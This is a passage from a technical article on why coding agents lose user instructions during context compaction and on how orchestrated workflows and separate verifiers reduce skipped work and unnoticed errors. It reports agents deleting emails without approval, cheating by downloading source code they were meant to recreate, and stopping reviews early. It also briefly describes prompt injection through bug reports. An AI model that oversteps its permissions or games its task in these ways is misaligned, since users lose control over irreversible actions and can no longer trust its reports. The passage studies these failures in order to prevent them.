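The actual figure was about one rule lower. A likely reason is that the chance of losing a rule varies greatly between models and between rules. Suppose half the runs used a model that loses each rule with a probability of 60 per cent per compaction, and the other half used one with a probability of 2 per cent. On average, 0.93 rules would be missing after the first compaction but only 1.77 after the tenth, because by then the first model would have lost almost all its rules and the second would still have most of its own. The GPT models also compacted more often than Opus, so they probably account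 for more of the later summaries, which may explain part of the rise.

### What real users lose

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat that included compaction. A model extracted 269 constraints that were still in force, and a judge model checked whether the next summary included each one. The summaries omitted 19 per cent of the constraints overall, or 24.5 per cent according to a second judge from a different model family.

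| Kind of instruction | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| Feature requirement, such as adding a warning | 6.2% |
| Process instruction, such as pausing for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion, such as leaving a file alone | 36.8% |

The pattern fits the idea that summaries are more likely to keep details of what the agent has to build. It also means the overall figure understates the risk of losing the instructions people most often rely on to limit an agent. Yue's instruction to wait for her approval was the kind that summaries left out more than a third of the time.

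### Whether lost rules lead to violations

In ProgramBench, some agents cheated, for instance by downloading the source code they were supposed to recreate. The paper's main text says the cheating began before the first compaction, so it could not have started because a summary dropped the rules. The counts in the appendix support this only for Opus 4.6, which first broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 cheating runs, compared with 1 of 11 for GPT-5.4 and 0 of 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

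The GPT models mostly began cheating after a summary had dropped the rule they broke, but their summaries dropped most rules nearly every time, so the two would often coincide even if they were unrelated. To test the link, Salle and colleagues compared how often agents broke rules that a summary had dropped and rules that it had kept. Agents broke 0.6 per cent of the dropped rules before the next summary (23 of 3,940 cases) and 0.3 per cent of the kept ones (3 of 1,040). In the SWE-chat sessions, among rules that became relevant again, they broke 29 per cent of the dropped ones (7 of 24) and 19 per cent of the kept ones (26 of 137). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both comparisons, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

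The inbox test gives stronger evidence because the researchers added or withheld the rule themselves. The agent also had a reason to break the rule, since deleting emails is the obvious next step after listing which ones to delete. By contrast, an agent rebuilding a program may never need the internet, whether or not it remembers the ban. A lost rule is probably most dangerous when nothing else stops the agent from taking the obvious next step.

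### Why the two studies report such different losses

Wang and colleagues found that 17 per cent of rules survived, while Salle and colleagues found that 81 per cent did in real sessions. Part of the difference comes from what they counted. More than a third of the constraints from SWE-chat were feature requirements, which describe the task itself and would mostly not qualify as side constraints. About 64 per cent of process instructions and scope exclusions survived, still far more than 17 per cent.

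The models are probably the main reason the studies differ. Wang and colleagues mainly tested open models that can run on a single graphics processor, whereas the SWE-chat sessions came from people using Claude Code. Even within ProgramBench, Opus 4.6 summaries kept an average of 83 per cent of the rules and GPT-5.3-Codex summaries kept 9 per cent, a difference as wide as the gap between the studies.

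Wang and colleagues also put each rule at the beginning of a conversation, the worst position in their tests, and often in unrelated text. Real users give instructions throughout a session, usually about the work in progress. But artificial conversations can't account for the whole gap, because the summaries also lost at least 71 per cent of the constraints from real GitHub issues. Context size is an even less likely explanation. Although retention fell as conversations grew longer, Opus 4.6 kept most of its rules in ProgramBench, where compaction began at 160,000 tokens or more.

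### Keeping rules outside the summary

The easiest remedy is a better summary prompt. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking for every lasting constraint, retention in the difficult chat conversations rose from 1.3 to 24.8 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 per cent for Qwen3-30B, but both models still lost most of the rules.

The paper's more effective remedy keeps lasting instructions in a list separate from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any instruction it judges is meant to last. The harness attaches the list to the summary after each compaction. The model caught 90.3 to 95.1 per cent of the planted rules. With the list attached, the share of obedient responses rose from about 54 per cent to between 93.4 and 96.3 per cent. Reading all the user messages in a 100,000-token conversation took at most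 13 seconds.

Those results come from planted rules, most of which were explicitly worded to apply to the whole session. A real user may write "leave the tests alone for now", and the extractor would have to infer how long that lasts. The procedure also never removes rules, so if Yue had eventually told her agent to go ahead, the list would still have contained the instruction to wait.

Users can achieve something similar by hand with a file such as CLAUDE.md. Rules that apply only to certain files are less reliable because, according to the third-party guide claudefa.st, they return after compaction only when the agent next reads a matching file. The user also has to recognise that a rule matters before it is lost. Yue's agent wrote her rule into its memory file after it had deleted the emails.

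Splitting the task among subagents might avoid some compaction altogether, but Salle and colleagues left that comparison to future research. For actions that are hard to undo, a permission check in the harness is safer than any of these methods. In the inbox test, a delete tool that required the user's confirmation would have prevented the unauthorised deletions in all 30 sessions, and in the 13 where the agent deleted emails despite having the rule in its context. Such a check works only for actions that a program can recognise, so an instruction to pause for review between phases would still have to reach the model as text.

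## How an orchestrated workflow divides, checks and combines the work

An agent may stop before reviewing the last 15 items on a list. A permission check can't prevent this, though it can stop an agent from deleting emails. A workflow addresses the problem by moving the list out of the model's context window and into a program. Models still review the items, but the program decides which item comes next and when the run ends.

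### From a request to a running script

A user starts a dynamic workflow by asking for one or by typing the keyword "ultracode" in a prompt. Claude writes a JavaScript script for the task. Depending on the permission settings, Claude Code then shows the user the planned phases and offers the script for inspection. A separate runtime executes the script in the background, so the user can continue the conversation.

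The script can't read files or run commands. It starts subagents to do that and processes their results with ordinary JavaScript. Anthropic's documentation describes a handful of special functions:

- `agent()` starts one subagent with a given prompt and returns its result.
- `pipeline()` takes a list and starts a subagent for each item.
- `parallel()` starts several agent tasks together and lets the script continue only when every one has ended.
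- `phase()` and `log()` show the user how the run is progressing.

In the documentation's sample script, one agent lists every TypeScript file in a folder. `pipeline()` then starts an agent for each file to look for missing authentication checks, and the script returns what they found.

A call to `agent()` can include a schema, which specifies the format of the answer. In a security review, the schema might require a finding and the line numbers that support it. If the answer still doesn't match after five attempts, the call fails. The schema ensures that line numbers are present in any accepted answer, but they may be wrong.

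The script can name a model for each stage. Otherwise, subagents use the model from the user's session. The script can also give a subagent its own worktree, a separate copy of the repository's files, so agents editing in parallel don't overwrite each other's work.

Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* says that the plan stays on track however big the task gets, because the script holds it outside the conversation. This is true of the list and order of the steps, since compaction can't remove items from a JavaScript array. But if Claude wrote a poor plan, the script will still execute it.

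Users can't give new instructions during a run, which pauses only for permission prompts and usage limits. A single workflow therefore can't easily follow an instruction like Yue's, to suggest deletions and then wait. Anthropic advises running each stage that needs sign-off as a separate workflow. The first workflow would suggest deletions, and the user would start the second only after approving them.

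In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier also reviews the agents' actions, and it doesn't treat a prompt written by the script as a request from the user. If a script passes a subagent an invented approval like the one in the inbox test, the classifier should not count it as the user's permission.

### Limits, failures and restarts

By default, up to 16 subagents run at once, and a single run can start up to 1,000 in total. Each call to `pipeline()` or `parallel()` accepts up to 4,096 items. The runtime rejects a longer list with an error, because silently shortening it would drop part of the work.

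A softer limit matters more for a 50-item review. By default, Claude Code's guideline is to use fewer than 10 agents, or fewer than 5 for Pro subscribers on recent versions. If Claude follows it and splits 50 items among nine workers, each worker gets five or six items and can again stop before the last one. The guideline is only advice, so a user who wants one agent per item can ask for that or choose a larger setting.

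A subagent can also stop producing output. It restarts up to five times, and if it stalls again, `pipeline()` records an empty result and continues. The sample script removes empty results in its last line, so a file whose agent failed disappears from the audit, and a reader could easily mistake it for a file with no problems. Claude Code's built-in research workflow handles this better, because it lists as unverified any claim its verifiers couldn't check.

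Claude Code saves each agent's result so that the user can resume an interrupted run. On a relaunch, it goes through the agents in the order they started and reuses their saved results until it reaches an agent that failed or whose prompt has changed. It reruns that agent and every later one. If the third of 50 workers failed, a relaunch would repeat 48 reviews, including those that had finished. The script has to make the same calls each time, so Claude Code doesn't let it read the clock or generate random numbers.

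### The six patterns

Anthropic's June post describes six patterns that Claude can combine in a workflow. It doesn't match each pattern to the three failures, but the likely connections follow from what the patterns do.

| Pattern | What happens | Failure it should reduce, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out-and-synthesize | One agent handles each part of the task. A synthesis step waits for all of them, then merges their results. | Agentic laziness: an agent that stops early affects only its own part. Goal drift: a short task may need no compaction. |
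| Loop until done | The script keeps starting agents until a condition is met, such as no more errors. | Agentic laziness: an agent can't end the work by declaring it finished. |
| Adversarial verification | A separate agent looks for faults in each result, using a rubric. | Self-preferential bias: the verifier doesn't see the work as its own earlier turn. |
| Generate-and-filter | Agents produce many ideas, and a rubric or test removes duplicates and weak ones. | Self-preferential bias: an idea has to pass a check that its author doesn't control. |
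| Tournament | Several agents attempt the same task in different ways. A judge compares the results in pairs until one is left. | Self-preferential bias: the judge wrote none of the entries. |
| Classify-and-act | A classifier identifies the kind of task, and the script sends it to a suitable agent. | None directly. It mainly matches the task to the right model or instructions. |

How well "loop until done" works depends on the stopping condition. A type checker, which finds certain programming errors automatically, gives the script an objective reason to continue. "No new findings" is a weaker condition, because an agent may find nothing simply by searching carelessly. If each round of a bug search has a 30 per cent chance of overlooking every remaining bug, a script that stops after one empty round would end too early 30 per cent of the time. Waiting for two empty rounds in a row, as in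 one of Anthropic's sample prompts, would reduce that to 9 per cent if the rounds are independent. Agents that use the same model and prompt will probably overlook some of the same bugs, so the real figure is likely to be higher.

Generate-and-filter and tournaments help against self-preferential bias only if the script has a separate agent do the judging. If the judge and all the competitors use the same model, its bias toward familiar text shouldn't favour any of them much. The bias could matter when a Claude model compares an entry from another Claude model with one from GPT.

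A knockout tournament with eight entries uses eight agents to write the entries and seven to compare them. Anthropic considers comparisons more reliable than absolute scores and also suggests them for sorting lists of more than 1,000 rows, with a separate agent for each comparison. However, one run couldn't complete such a sort, because it can start only 1,000 agents, and sorting 1,000 items by comparing pairs generally takes at least 8,500 comparisons. Anthropic's other suggestion, ranking smaller groups in parallel and then merging them, needs far fewer agents.

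None of the six patterns deals specifically with goal drift. The closest is a use of verification that Anthropic recommends for rules Claude keeps missing even when they are in CLAUDE.md. The workflow gives each rule its own verifier, and another agent acts as a sceptic to reduce false alarms. This should help because the verifier sees the rule in a short prompt instead of 100,000 tokens earlier in its context, and it can catch a violation even if the worker never saw the rule.

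Classify-and-act can also improve security. For workflows that sort bug reports or support requests, Anthropic suggests barring the agents that read untrusted public text from taking high-privilege actions, and having other agents act on the information. A malicious instruction hidden in a bug report would then reach an agent with little power to carry it out, although that agent could still pass it on.

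### A security review with one worker and one verifier per item

The following pseudocode combines fan-out-and-synthesize with adversarial verification:

```
items = args.items                  # the user supplies all 50

results = pipeline(items, item =>
    review = agent("Review this item", item)
    if review failed:
        return item, "not reviewed"

    verdict = agent("Try to refute this review", item, review)
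    if verdict failed:
        return item, review, "not verified"

    return item, review, verdict
)

summary = agent("Merge these into one report", results)
return summary, results
```

If no agent fails, the script starts 101 agents: 50 workers, 50 verifiers and one that merges the results. The script returns the full results along with the summary, so the user can count the 50 entries.

The loop guarantees that the script assigns every item to a worker. Each worker receives only one item, so it can't skip the last 15, and an item whose worker fails stays in the results as "not reviewed". But the script can't detect whether a worker examined its item carefully. A worker might glance at one function, find nothing and return a correctly formatted answer. If one worker in ten does this, five of the 50 items get a shallow review, but the results still list all 50 as reviewed.

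This is better than leaving out 15 items, but the shallow reviews may be harder to find. A single run's log shows which files the agent never opened, but in the workflow every worker may have opened its file and some may still have reviewed it poorly. If each worker has a 90 per cent chance of doing a thorough job, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 do so is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. How many shallow reviews the verifiers catch depends on whether they look at the code again or only check that the review sounds plausible.

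The number of tokens depends heavily on the task. For a rough estimate, suppose that:

- every agent starts with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions
- each item requires 20,000 tokens of code
- each review takes 2,000 tokens and each verdict 1,000
- the final report takes 5,000 tokens
- a single agent reviews all 50 items just as thoroughly, without verification

| Part of the work | Calculation | Tokens |
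|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10,000 + 50 × 22,000 | 1,110,000 |
| 50 workers | 50 × (10,000 + 20,000 + 2,000) | 1,600,000 |
| 50 verifiers | 50 × (10,000 + 20,000 + 2,000 + 1,000) | 1,650,000 |
| Merging agent | 10,000 + 50 × 3,000 + 5,000 | 165,000 |
| Whole workflow | | 3,415,000 |

On these assumptions, the workflow uses about three times as many tokens as the single agent, and about half of the workflow's tokens go to verification. If the single agent stopped after 35 items, it would use only 780,000 tokens, so some of the workflow's extra tokens would go to work that the single agent skipped.

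The estimate counts each piece of text once, but the harness actually resends the conversation at every turn, and caching reduces the computation needed to process the repeated text. Counting this repeated text would narrow the gap and could reverse it, because one long conversation has much more history to resend than many short ones. Agents in the same workflow can also share a cached copy of their standing instructions. However, real workflows may repeat rounds or send rejected work back, which the estimate leaves out.

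The table also shows that context problems could return in the merging agent, which uses 165,000 tokens, by far the most in the workflow. Each worker uses only 32,000, whereas the single agent would have to compact its conversation several times in a 200,000-token window. Code could do part of the merging agent's job, such as counting the findings and listing the items that remain open, and leave a model to write only the explanation.

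### What the code guarantees

A correctly written script can guarantee that every item on the list gets an agent, that verification follows the review and that merging waits until all the agents have finished or failed. It can also limit the number of rounds and record failures. These guarantees don't weaken as the run gets longer, whereas a single agent has to remember the same procedure in a context window that fills up with code.

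The list itself may still depend on a model. In Anthropic's sample script, an agent finds the files, and if it overlooks one, the loop never audits it. The result would still look complete because every file on the list would have been audited. The pseudocode above avoids this because the user supplies the 50 items. When the user supplies no list, a command that prints every file in the folder is safer than an agent's memory of what it saw, although the script would rely on an agent to run the command and return its full output.

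Claude also decides how to split the task and what to tell each worker. If it splits a security review by file, for example, even thorough workers could miss a vulnerability that arises only when two files interact, because no worker would see both. Claude may also write the rubric, and a verifier that applies a bad rubric consistently will still approve bad work.

Verdicts and merging also depend on a model's judgement. The synthesis step can guarantee that the merging agent receives all 50 results, but the agent may still leave out a serious finding or combine two separate problems into one. Similarly, code can strictly enforce a stop condition such as "stop when the verifier approves", but the condition is only as reliable as the verifier's judgement.

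Program checks can replace some of these judgements. A verifier can run the tests and base its verdict on the result, or the script can confirm that every serious finding from the workers has an entry in the final report. The user can also read the script before it runs and correct how it divides the work, which is harder when an agent decides turn by turn. Rerunning a saved workflow repeats the same orchestration, though the agents may give different answers.

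### Other ways to organise the work

Before dynamic workflows existed, developers could coordinate several Claude Code sessions with their own scripts. Anthropic calls these static workflows and says they tend to be more generic because they have to handle every case. But a team can test a static script once and reuse it, while Claude can make a new orchestration mistake each time it writes a script for a new task.

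*The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) describes the "Ralph Wiggum" loop, a simple example of a fixed design. The loop picks the next task from a file, has an agent make the change, and runs the tests and other checks. If they pass, it commits the change and marks the task as done. The next task starts with an empty context window, and the project's history and a progress log carry information between rounds.

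This design keeps the list outside the context window and gives each task a fresh context, but it needs only one agent at a time. If those two features account for most of the reduction in laziness and drift, running many agents in parallel mainly saves time. The same loop could also include a verifier as another step.

Anthropic's engineers built a different fixed design, a harness with three agents, for developing whole applications. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator built the application, and an evaluator tested it. The agents communicated through files.

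In the first version, the generator worked on one feature at a time. Before it wrote any code, it proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. The agreement for a video game's level editor contained 27 test criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running application like a user and graded it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the generator had to try again.

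Agreeing on the criteria in advance makes it harder for the generator to lower its standard to fit what it has built. But two models negotiated the criteria and one of them graded the work, so the threshold was less objective than a test suite.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineers removed the division into features and moved the evaluation to the end. The generator then worked coherently for more than two hours without the divisions that Opus 4.5 had needed. The planner and evaluator remained useful, the evaluator mainly on the hardest parts of the application. Anthropic concluded that every part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that developers should retest these assumptions when a new model appears. The same applies to dynamic workflows, because a newer model may not need a division that helped an earlier one.

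OpenAI's coding agent Codex leaves more of the coordination to a model. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the main agent starts the subagents, waits for all the results it requested and combines them into one response. In one example, the user asks for six agents to review a code change, one each for security, bugs and four other concerns. The user can list all six reviews in the prompt, but no script checks that the main agent starts them all.

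That documentation also described an experimental tool that worked much more like the 50-item loop. Codex read a spreadsheet and started one worker for each row. Each worker had to report its result exactly once, and Codex marked the row with an error if the worker ended without reporting. Failed items therefore stayed visible by default, unlike in Anthropic's sample script. A newer version of OpenAI's documentation no longer mentions the tool. This version recommends trying parallel agents first on tasks that mostly involve reading, such as exploration and testing, and being more careful when several agents edit code, because their changes can conflict.

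Claude Code has other options for parallel work. Its `/batch` command splits one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each in its own worktree. In agent teams, an experimental feature, a lead agent supervises other agents that can message one another and may share a task list. Anthropic warns that agent teams don't give members their own worktrees, so the user should assign each one different files. The lead decides turn by turn what happens next, so it could end the work too early even if the task list covers everything.

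### When a workflow is unnecessary

For regular coding tasks, Anthropic suggests asking "does it really need more compute?" It recommends workflows mainly for complex, high-value work. Experience with the three-agent harness suggests a more specific test, whether the model can already do the task reliably alone. If it can, a separate evaluator is mostly an extra expense. A model can usually handle a small change alone if there is a good test suite, but it may not be able to review 50 items reliably without an automatic check.

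When the answer is unclear, Anthropic recommends trying the workflow on one folder before running it on the whole repository. The progress view shows each agent's token use, and the user can stop the run at any time. Claude Code displays a warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or its projected use passes 1.5 million tokens, but it doesn't pause the run. The 50-item review would exceed both thresholds.

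Users can also set a token budget in the prompt. Anthropic's example is 10,000 tokens, which is fewer than even one of the 50 workers in the estimate above would use. A budget that is too small can therefore cause the incomplete review that the workflow was supposed to prevent. Users can instead save money by using a smaller model for simple stages, such as finding the files, and keeping the stronger one for the review.

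## Whether a separate verifier catches what the author missed

In the estimate for the 50-item security review, the verifiers use about half the tokens. Using that many is justified only if the verifiers catch enough of the workers' mistakes without rejecting too much good work.

### Errors missed and good work rejected

Suppose a workflow has n items and the authors (the agents that do the work) get a share e of them wrong. The verifier passes a share m of the wrong items, its miss rate, and rejects a share f of the good ones, its false-alarm rate. Then

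errors left = n × e × m

good items rejected = n × (1 − e) × f

The numbers below are illustrative. With 50 items and e = 0.1, the authors make five errors, and f is 0.1 in both rows.

| Miss rate | Errors caught | Errors left | Good items rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 31% |

A verifier might have the higher miss rate because it shares the author's blind spots. The relevant miss rate is for this author's errors, so a verifier can do well on a general test and still miss most of them. A miss rate of 0.6 is plausible, because the large models that Chen and colleagues tested preferred their own faulty programs to correct ones about 60% of the time.

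A second verifier may help less than expected. If two verifiers each miss 60 per cent of five errors independently, an average of 1.8 errors remain. If they always miss the same errors, three remain. And if one objection is enough to reject an item, independent false alarms raise the share of good items rejected from 10 to 19 per cent, or from 4.5 to about 8.6 of 45 items.

False alarms also matter more as authors make fewer errors. With e = 0.02, one of the 50 items is wrong, and the better verifier in the table would on average reject 4.9 good items while catching 0.8 bad ones.

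### What a verifier can be independent of

A verifier can differ from the author in its context, its model or its evidence, and each difference removes a different source of error.

| Difference from the author | What it can remove | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| New context, same model | Leniency towards its own earlier turn, and assumptions from the conversation | The model's misunderstandings and gaps in knowledge |
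| Different model | Mistakes peculiar to the author's model, and its preference for familiar text | Mistakes that both models make |
| Evidence from tests, compilers or running the code | False beliefs about what the code does | Faults that the tests don't cover, and a misreading of the task that the tests share |

### The same model in a new context

Khullar and colleagues found that models judge a patch more strictly when it appears in a new context than when it appears as their own earlier turn. It is less clear whether a new context helps a model find specific errors.

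Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this on 30 pieces by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. The same model reviewed every piece under four conditions, and a program matched its findings to the planted errors. In the table, recall is the share of planted errors a review found, and precision is the share of its findings that matched a planted error. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, calculated per review and then averaged.

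| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, with only the work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, with the work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A second review in the original session did clearly worse than a review in a new session. But the new session's lead over a single review in the original session was only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. The first version of the paper reported a significant advantage, based on the first of three runs. Song later found that the advantage did not hold across runs. He excluded one run of same-session reviews because 92 per cent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Including that run would have made the advantage statistically significant,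 so the conclusion depends on data that nobody can verify.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Khullar and colleagues. The model planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original session probably contained none of the model's own mistakes to bias its review. Song's comparison also changes two things at once, because the reviewer in the new session did not see the original request.

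All four kinds of review missed more than 70 per cent of the planted errors. The precision figures are harder to interpret because real faults that nobody had planted counted as false alarms, while the matching program could credit a finding that named the right line but described the wrong problem.

### A different model

In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same work to models from other developers, which were not automatically better reviewers. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of about 32 per cent, not significantly better than Claude's 28.6 per cent in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored between 24 and 27 per cent.

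Combining two models looked more promising in the first run, where one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on 145 of the errors. The mixed pair found 82 and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain over two Claude reviews may therefore come partly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude, and not only from using a different model.

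The two models also missed many of the same errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, the number that both missed would have been about

150 × (94/150) × (86/150) ≈ 54

Both models missed the same 65 errors. Some errors are harder to find than others, so two models' misses would overlap even if the models had nothing else in common.

A different model can also raise false alarms. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false findings by outside models to the reviewer's own training data. In 136 of these, the reviewer objected that a feature or tool associated with the author's model did not exist. Song classified the findings by keyword search, and nobody checked the results by hand. Even so, a reviewer with older knowledge may reject correct code that uses something new.

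*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better experiment for code alone, because it used hidden tests to check whether each program worked. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 recent programming-contest problems, and then each reviewed both sets. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version.

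| Author | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed most of its own failing drafts, so a useful reviewer doesn't have to be a different model. A different model can also make drafts worse, as GPT-5.5 did when it reviewed Claude's. Xiang and colleagues suggest that review helps when the reviewer is stronger than the author, which fits their results. They attribute the result of Claude's self-review to Claude having already checked its work thoroughly while writing it. But only ten of Claude's drafts were failing, so the study is weak evidence of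 how well either model finds Claude's mistakes.

The results also show why review can do harm. If a reviewer fixes a share x of the failing drafts and breaks a share b of the working ones, it raises the pass rate only when

e × x > (1 − e) × b

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it fixed 79 per cent of the incorrect ones and broke 6 per cent of the correct ones. At those rates, review fixes more programs than it breaks if the author's error rate is above about 7 per cent. At an error rate of 5 per cent, it would break more than it fixed.

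Part of this harm comes from the design, which did not let the reviewer simply leave a comment. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working solution with a different algorithm that failed. Xiang and colleagues propose making the reviewer decide, before it writes any code, whether to intervene. In a workflow, the verifier could return only a verdict and the evidence for it, so a false alarm would waste time but not immediately damage the code.

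### Mistakes that models share

Using another company's model as the verifier is meant to reduce shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on one set of questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

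Some of that agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will give the same correct answer and the study will count it as a shared mistake. The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often a verifier goes wrong on an item that the author got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. A judge therefore marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same wrong answer itself. As a result, judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models related to the judge.

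*Great Models Think Alike* used a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions by chance, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, calculated

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

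If those two models agreed on 90 per cent of questions, their similarity would be about 0.47. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct on 71 per cent of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate. More capable models also made more similar mistakes. The models in both studies are now old and the tasks were mostly multiple-choice, so the direction of the trend is more useful than the percentages.

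*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) provides more direct evidence for code. It repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program and often made the same mistakes. In the new experiment, coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, wrote the program using 23 models and three programming languages. The researchers then ran a million random inputs through each of the 48 versions that had passed an initial screening. At least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

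Majority voting still cut the average number of failures by about two thirds, from 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a group of three. If the versions had failed independently, the average for three would have been less than one, so shared mistakes removed much of the possible benefit. Even so, 68 per cent of the possible groups of three did not fail on any input.

If those failures come from an ambiguous instruction, a verifier with a new context or a different model may misread the instruction in the same way. The remedy is then a clearer instruction, or an agent that asks the user what they meant.

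### Debate and voting

Workflows can also let several verifiers discuss an item before they decide. *Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that this helps. In its model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight, picks an answer at random in proportion to the weights, and adds weight to any answer it hears from other agents.

Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it is right 60 per cent of the time. It hears one answer from another agent with the same weights. If that answer is right, its chance of being right rises to 4/6, and if the answer is wrong, its chance falls to 3/6. On average, its chance becomes

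0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

which is where it began. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected value stays the same in this way a martingale. A majority vote of three independent agents, by contrast, would be right in 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8 per cent of cases.

The argument assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this argument with a theory in which debate can beat voting if one agent contributes a response strongly consistent with the truth. A coding agent that brings a failing test to the discussion might meet that condition, while three agents with only opinions might not.

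Experiments mostly find small gains. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models by having three copies of each debate questions about knowledge, ethics and safety. In the control, the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. On questions with a known answer, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the initial answers for two of the models. The gain for the third was too small to be sure of. Debate also raised the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with the control.

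The agents often seemed to change their minds before they had worked through the arguments. When the researchers made them answer immediately after reading the other agents' messages, 65.4 per cent of Qwen3.5-9B's changes in debate were already present, compared with 22.3 per cent in the control. Much of the reasoning that followed therefore supported a choice the model had already made.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents are less likely to correct a wrong answer when the majority supports it, and *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that more rounds of discussion before a vote lowered accuracy on a set of reasoning questions. None of this research tested code review, and stronger models may resist bad arguments better. But it is a good reason to collect each verifier's verdict before the verifiers see one another's, because a unanimous verdict after discussion is weaker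 evidence than the same verdict from separate reviews.

### Whether hostile instructions find more faults

In the pseudocode for the security review, the verifier's prompt includes the instruction "Try to refute this review". An instruction like this could make the verifier more careful or just make it object more often.

The closest evidence is Jin and Chen (2026), *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, which varied how much criticism the prompt required but did not tell models to attack the code. Five models judged correct and faulty versions of more than 700 short programs without running them. With one prompt, they only had to judge whether the code met the requirement. With the longest, a model that answered no also had to explain what was wrong and supply a fix. The table shows results on HumanEval, a set of small Python tasks.

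| Model | Prompt | Faulty programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict only | 2.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | Verdict, explanation and fix | 0% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict only | 2.4% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict, explanation and fix | 0.6% | 36.0% |

The longer prompt caught more faults, but the shorter prompt had missed few. In the example with 50 items and five errors, at Claude's rates, the longer prompt would catch about 0.09 more errors and reject 4.4 more good items, or nearly 50 extra false alarms for each extra error caught. GPT-4o's trade-off would be worse. The effect varied, and an open model from Mistral accepted more faulty HumanEval programs when the prompt asked it to explain its verdict.

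The miss rates here are far below those in Song's experiments, partly because a reviewer of a short function can give the right verdict without identifying the fault, while Song's reviewers had to find each error in a longer piece. Also, a model that rejects a quarter of all correct programs will catch some faulty ones by chance.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. In 48 per cent, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without an example that anyone could check. In another 14 per cent, it invented a requirement. This suggests that asking the verifier for an input on which the code gives the wrong result would be better than telling it to "be adversarial". The script should then run the code on that input. Jin and Chen propose a similar filter, which runs both the original program and the reviewer's fix on tests before it accepts the objection.

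When a real fault doesn't come with such an input, a workflow can have a sceptic examine each objection, as Anthropic recommends for checking rules, though the sceptic will make mistakes too. Suppose the better verifier from the first table catches four errors and raises 4.5 false alarms, and the sceptic dismisses 60 per cent of the false alarms but also 20 per cent of the valid objections. The workflow then rejects 1.8 good items instead of 4.5, but 1.8 errors remain instead of one.

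### What tests can and cannot settle

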